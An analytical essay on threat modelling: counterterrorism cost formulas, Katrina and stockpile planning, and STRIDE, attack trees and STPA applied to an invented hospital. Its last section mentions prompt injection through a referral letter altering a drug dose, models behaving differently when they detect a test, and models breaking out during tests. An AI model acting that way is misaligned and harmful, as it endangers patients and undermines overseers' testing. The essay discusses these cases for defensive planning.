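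Some harms are also so much worse than others that they deserve funding even if they are unlikely. In 2005, federal officials argued that an airborne anthrax attack could kill thousands of people in a city such as New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*. That is a good reason to hold antibiotics and some vaccine, but a weaker one to buy the last few million doses. Planners should compare the benefit of those doses with that of the first few million masks.

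A threat may also be rare because defences work. Suppose terrorists attempt ten attacks a year in a country and the police stop nine. Someone who counted only the attack that succeeded might conclude that the police were a waste of money.

The best-known attempt to test counterterrorism spending is by John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they avoided estimating the chance of an attack. They asked how many attacks would have to be on the way for the spending to pay for itself:

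$$N = \frac{C}{L \times r}$$

Here $C$ is the yearly cost of the measures, $L$ is the loss from one successful attack, $r$ is the share of losses that the measures prevent, and $N$ is the number of attacks a year that would otherwise succeed. They put the increase in US homeland security spending since 2001 at $75 billion a year and assumed that it prevented 45% of losses. If a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would cause a loss of $100 million, $N$ is about 1,667 a year, or more than four a day.

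This method answers much of the argument that attacks are rare because defences work. Anyone who credits the extra spending alone must believe that there would be several car bombs a day without it. The two researchers did not reject all security measures. In an earlier study, they estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals.

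Their critics reply that nobody can read the probability of a deliberate attack from past frequency. Attackers learn, choose their moment and look for whatever the defenders have neglected, as Brown and Cox argued about terrorism risk in general. The past is a better guide to hurricanes, which do not study the levees. The formula also gives very different answers for larger attacks:

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed for the spending to pay |
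|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $200 billion | One every 14 months |
| $5 trillion | One every 30 years |

The last row might represent a nuclear explosion in a large city. No act of nuclear terrorism has ever occurred, but that doesn't rule out one attack in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack extremely unlikely, but that is a judgment about terrorists' abilities that the formula can't confirm or refute. Even if the critics are right, their argument supports spending on nuclear terrorism in particular and gives little support to a rule that stops New Orleans from buying boats.

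### Four questions about an omitted threat

Every threat model leaves something out, so an omission alone is not evidence of neglect. It looks more like a deliberate choice if the people responsible considered the threat, recorded why they gave it lower priority, checked that another body had the duty and the means to deal with it, and named an event that would make them reconsider. These criteria test how people made the decision, so a decision can meet them all and still turn out badly.

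| Question | Hurricanes before Katrina | Masks before COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials consider the threat? | Yes, in exercises and warnings | Yes, in the 2010 review and the 2015 plan |
| Did they record a reason? | They recorded a priority, but no comparison of risks | They ranked masks lower, but did not explain the danger of the gap |
| Did another body have the duty? | FEMA did, without enough money or staff | Hospitals did in part, but the stockpile was their reserve |
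| Did anything reopen the choice? | The 2004 hurricanes did, too slowly | The 2009 pandemic did, with little effect on spending |

Before Katrina, planners rehearsed their response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, striking New Orleans, but FEMA staff then lost the funding to attend follow-up workshops. A presidential directive required DHS to emphasise terrorism while balancing it against natural disasters. DHS began its planning with 15 disaster scenarios from the president's Homeland Security Council, 12 of them terrorist attacks. Nobody ranked the scenarios by risk because, according to DHS, their purpose was to identify the capabilities that emergency services needed. That is a fair use of scenarios, but DHS still needed another way to balance terrorism against natural disasters.

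After four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, FEMA started seven projects to fix the problems it had found. Revised funding requests for four of them were due on 26 August 2005, three days before Katrina. Giving terrorism the largest share of new money after 2001 was defensible, but that didn't justify neglecting FEMA, which still had to handle hurricanes and lacked the staff to do so.

The stockpile's managers met the test better than the people who overruled them, since they had considered masks and asked to buy less anthrax vaccine. Holding some of the vaccine was a reasonable priority, but nobody recorded a good reason for keeping the quantity so high after the analyses of 2007 to 2015. The annual review could have reopened the question, but officials skipped it in 2017, 2018 and 2019 because a reorganisation had left nobody responsible for completing it.

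In March 2021 the White House announced an audit of the Strategic National Stockpile, according to *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2024, Government Executive reported that the stockpile's main guidance document still dated from 2014 and did not reflect which agency was now in charge.

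## How can defenders find the threats their model leaves out?

The officials who ran the US medical stockpile knew they were short of masks, but other gaps in defenses exist because nobody has thought of the threat. Defenders have several methods for finding such threats. These methods start from different points, such as a diagram of the system, an attacker's goal or an unacceptable outcome, so they tend to miss different threats.

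An invented hospital can illustrate four of them. Its doctors order medicines on a computer, and a server sends each order to a locked cabinet on the ward. A nurse logs in with a badge and PIN, and the right drawer opens. Technicians refill the drawers. The medicines include fentanyl, a powerful painkiller that people steal.

### STRIDE and attack trees

Microsoft's STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of computer threat. Analysts diagram the system's users, programs and data stores, and the data that flows between them. They then check each part against the kinds of threat that apply to it. All six apply to a program, for example, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to a user.

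| Kind of threat | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A thief logs in with a nurse's badge and PIN |
| Tampering | Someone changes a dose on its way to the cabinet |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Nurses share a login, so each can deny taking a missing vial |
| Information disclosure | A visitor reads prescriptions on an unlocked screen |
| Denial of service | Ransomware keeps the drawers shut |
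| Elevation of privilege | A technician finds a way to approve orders |

STRIDE tends to miss harm that involves no break-in. If a nurse logs in as herself, takes a vial for a real patient and keeps half of it, she has not posed as anyone or exceeded her access. A technician who puts the wrong strength of a drug in a drawer doesn't fit STRIDE's categories well either.

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into steps, some of which are alternatives and some of which must all be completed. Analysts can estimate the effort each step takes, add up the effort for the steps an attacker has to combine, and then look for the easiest route.

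| Way to steal fentanyl | Steps | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Use a colleague's login | Copy the badge (4 hours) and learn the PIN (2 hours) | 6 hours |
| Rob the delivery van | Learn its route (8 hours) and break in (2 hours) | 10 hours |
| Keep the rest of a half-used vial | Persuade a colleague to sign that it was thrown away (1 hour) | 1 hour |

A fingerprint reader might raise the effort of using a colleague's login from 6 hours to 20, but the easiest theft would still take 1 hour. The hospital would do better to make sure witnesses watch. However, an attack tree for theft has no branch for ransomware, and accidents don't fit naturally into any such tree because they have no attacker.

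### A grid of threats and measures

Analysts can also make a grid with several threats across the top and every measure down the side, then record how each measure affects each threat, including any harm the measure does. The residual-risk formula needs numbers in the cells, but analysts can find gaps using written descriptions alone.

| Measure | Theft by staff | Ransomware | Wrong drug in drawer | Faulty software update |
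|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint login | Shows who opened the drawer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Barcode scan at the bedside | No effect | No effect | Catches most errors | No effect |
| Separate network for cabinets | No effect | Makes entry harder | No effect | May delay the repair |
| Emergency key and paper records | Makes theft easier | Keeps medicines available | No effect | Keeps medicines available |

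Only one measure helps against theft by staff, and the emergency key makes such theft easier. The hospital could keep the key in a sealed box, so that staff would notice if anyone used it. The grid can't reveal a threat that nobody added as a column. It also treats threats separately, so analysts might miss a thief who waits for the computers to fail and then asks for the key.

### Starting from the unacceptable outcome

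System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from unacceptable outcomes instead of adversaries. Analysts name a loss, such as a medicine harming a patient, and then the dangerous conditions that could lead to it, such as a drawer opening for a drug the patient should no longer get. They diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were never given, given at the wrong moment, stopped too soon or continued too long.

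Say a doctor learns of an allergy and cancels a drug order at 10:00. The drug cabinet fetches new instructions every ten minutes, next at 10:09, so it still lets a nurse take the drug at 10:04, and the patient gets it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives losses like this, in which every component operates properly, as a reason to use STPA. A STRIDE analyst might miss this one because nobody attacked anything. The remedy is for the cabinet to check for cancellations before it opens a drawer.

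STPA depends heavily on judgement. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. If the hospital's analysts don't list the exposure of patients' records as a loss, they are unlikely to find its causes. STPA also does little to help them imagine what a clever thief would try.

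### How well the methods work

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system. The students worked in teams over three successive years, using a catalogue of specific threats for each of STRIDE's six categories.

In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 if the time spent writing them up is included. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they missed 64% of the threats that applied to the system. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with more security built in and missed 69%.

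One student team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, but those that rated the search as harder tended to do better. The students generally didn't realise how much they had missed.

The researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in STRIDE's catalogue, so the students missed most of the threats on a list they had. If a student reported a real threat that wasn't in the catalogue, it would have counted as an error. The study therefore can't show how many threats STRIDE leaves out. Experienced professionals might miss fewer threats, although the students had more training than most people who used the method at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

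STRIDE still seems to have improved the students' work. Before using it, the four teams in the third year assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they asked for protected passwords, time limits on sessions and checks for suspicious logins.

Comparisons between methods are rarer. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 students tried attack trees and misuse cases, which are written accounts of how someone could abuse each function of a system. The students may have found more threats with attack trees, but the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct.

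The order of work can also affect which threats analysts find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of threat analysis in industry. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last, but the second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Considering risk first seems the better use of time, but people who rank threats early may also discard an unfamiliar one before they understand it.

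### Help from language models

Trials of language models give very different results, partly because they use different answer keys. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on two applications deliberately built with 70 known flaws. The researchers' own tool, which uses GPT-5, identified threats matching 65 of the flaws. Microsoft's older tool, which works from a fixed list, matched 39.

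Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature. The language model also found more of the other 60 flaws, 55 to the tool's 39, so its advantage was not limited to the AI feature. But its total of 65 out of 70 came from the best settings and, for the larger application, from two combined runs. The researchers did not count false alarms. GPT-5 might also have seen the applications during training. The researchers changed the applications' names, but that is only a partial remedy.

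*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools against the work of human novices and experts. The threat models covered two systems that identify people by physical traits such as fingerprints. The tools did poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had found.

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cloud system designs. The best result was almost 99% for naming the right STRIDE categories but only 50% for naming the specific techniques an attacker would use. The high score is less impressive than it looks because the measure does not penalise wrong answers, so a model that named all six categories every time could score 100%.

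All these trials used weaker models than those now available, so the low scores are probably out of date. Even with better models, defenders still need a good way to tell a useful threat from a plausible one. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, say a description should fit the particular system, explain why the threat matters, identify the design flaw and propose a remedy. At the hospital, "weak passwords" would not meet these criteria, but "the cabinets on ward 3 still use the factory PIN, so change it before a visitor finds it in the manual" would.

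### Red teams, incident reports and reviews

A red team plays the attacker and looks for a way in. Its value depends on its instructions, as the mock attacks on reactors showed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the results of testing AI models for misuse likewise depend on which experts take part, what resources they have and what kind of attacker they represent.

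The hospital should give its red team a goal, such as getting fentanyl out of the building, and let the team choose the route. If it tells the team to attack the cabinet server, it will learn nothing about half-used vials. The team should report to someone other than the manager who bought the cabinets. Even then, a red team is poorly suited to finding accidents such as the late cancellation.

Incident reports can reveal threats that nobody imagined. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for all of American aviation.

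Sharing incident reports helps most with rare events. A failure that each hospital can expect once in 50 years will happen about 20 times a year across 1,000 hospitals. AI developers have shared some incidents too, including break-ins by their models during tests. But people can report only what they notice, and they may keep quiet if they expect punishment. A detailed report can also help attackers if it circulates before anyone has fixed the flaw.

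Defenders also need to revisit the threats they excluded on purpose. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system. Analysts used these assumptions mostly to exclude threats from further study. At the hospital, analysts might exclude a threat by assuming that only staff can reach the cabinets' network, but that would stop being true once the manufacturer got remote access for repairs.

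A yearly review would eventually catch a threat created by a new connection, but reviewing the threat model whenever a connection is added would catch it sooner. Someone also has to be responsible for the reviews. The US stockpile missed three annual reviews because nobody was responsible for them. For AI agents, a year between reviews may be too long, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that today's threat models might become obsolete as the systems advance.

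### All-hazards planning

All-hazards planning builds abilities that are useful in many emergencies, such as communications, evacuation and backup power, so planners don't have to foresee the cause. The hospital's emergency key and paper records work equally well after ransomware, a flood or a bad update. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. A hospital that had practised working on paper in case of a hack would have been better prepared for this accident.

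The best evidence for a single general plan is that emergencies have much in common, as auditors found when they reviewed the government's list of capabilities before Hurricane Katrina. That overlap doesn't show how many lives a general plan saves compared with several specialised ones.

Critics object that all-hazards planning dilutes specialised defences. Practising evacuations, for example, does not produce a vaccine. General measures also work mostly after something has gone wrong, so they do little to stop a nurse from stealing fentanyl.

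The objection is sometimes right. Suppose the hospital faces five known threats that each cost $200,000 a year. A general measure that cuts every loss by 10% saves $100,000. At the same price, a specialised measure that cuts one of those losses by 80% is the better purchase because it saves $160,000. But the general measure also cuts losses from unlisted threats by 10%, so it becomes the better choice if those losses exceed $600,000 a year. The hospital can't know how large they are, though incident reports from other hospitals would help it guess.

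A programme with a mandate to prepare for all hazards may still concentrate its spending on a few, as the US stockpile did with anthrax and smallpox. A reasonable compromise is to pay first for abilities that help against many threats, then add specialised defences against severe harms that those abilities would not reduce.

### When the system itself may cause the harm

If the hospital adds a language model that reads doctors' notes and drafts orders, the old checklists need additions. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight threats for organisations that use language models. They include prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as an instruction, and over-reliance, in which people accept the model's output without checking it. A sentence hidden in a referral letter might change the dose in a drafted order, and a tired doctor might approve the order.

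Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also tells analysts to consider accidents as well as adversaries. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response, because a failure that happens once in a million uses could happen thousands of times a day in a popular product. This is a good reason to count failures per day instead of per use. It is a weak reason to leave likelihood out of the ranking, since a hospital with 1,000 orders a day would have such a failure only about once every three years.

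New methods designed for AI also miss threats. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a company's system for processing customers' emails. Nine of the ten threats on a standard list for language models were relevant to the system. The three methods together missed five of those nine, including flaws in components from suppliers and "excessive agency" (giving a model more freedom to act than is safe). The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched the list.

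Analysts disagree about whether to treat an AI system as an adversary. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that threat models include hostile agents that infiltrate teams and agents that manipulate people or other agents. Shostack, by contrast, lists attributing human traits or intent to a model as a threat in itself. People who think of the model as a colleague may expect guilt or remorse to restrain it.

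These positions are partly compatible, since an engineer can plan for a system that finds every gap in its limits without assuming intent. The choice matters more when the hospital interprets tests. If the model only makes mistakes, its error rate in a realistic test is a fair guide to its error rate on the ward, but a good score is much weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. However, assuming the worst of every model takes substantial resources and may distract staff from ordinary errors, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms. Anthropic's test incidents involved both a misconfigured network and reckless models, so an analyst looking for only one cause could have missed the other.

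Analysts can begin STPA without settling the question, because they start from the loss and treat the AI as something that people have to control. Carlucci and colleagues applied it and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally, based on public documents from real developers. Those documents didn't identify anyone responsible for four important tasks, including incident reporting and the decision to pause or restrict a model. They identified someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody who could reduce it. The developers may still have assigned these duties privately.

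The hospital can check its own plan for the same gap. If the plan lists who may approve the model to draft orders on more wards, it should also list who may switch the model off overnight.
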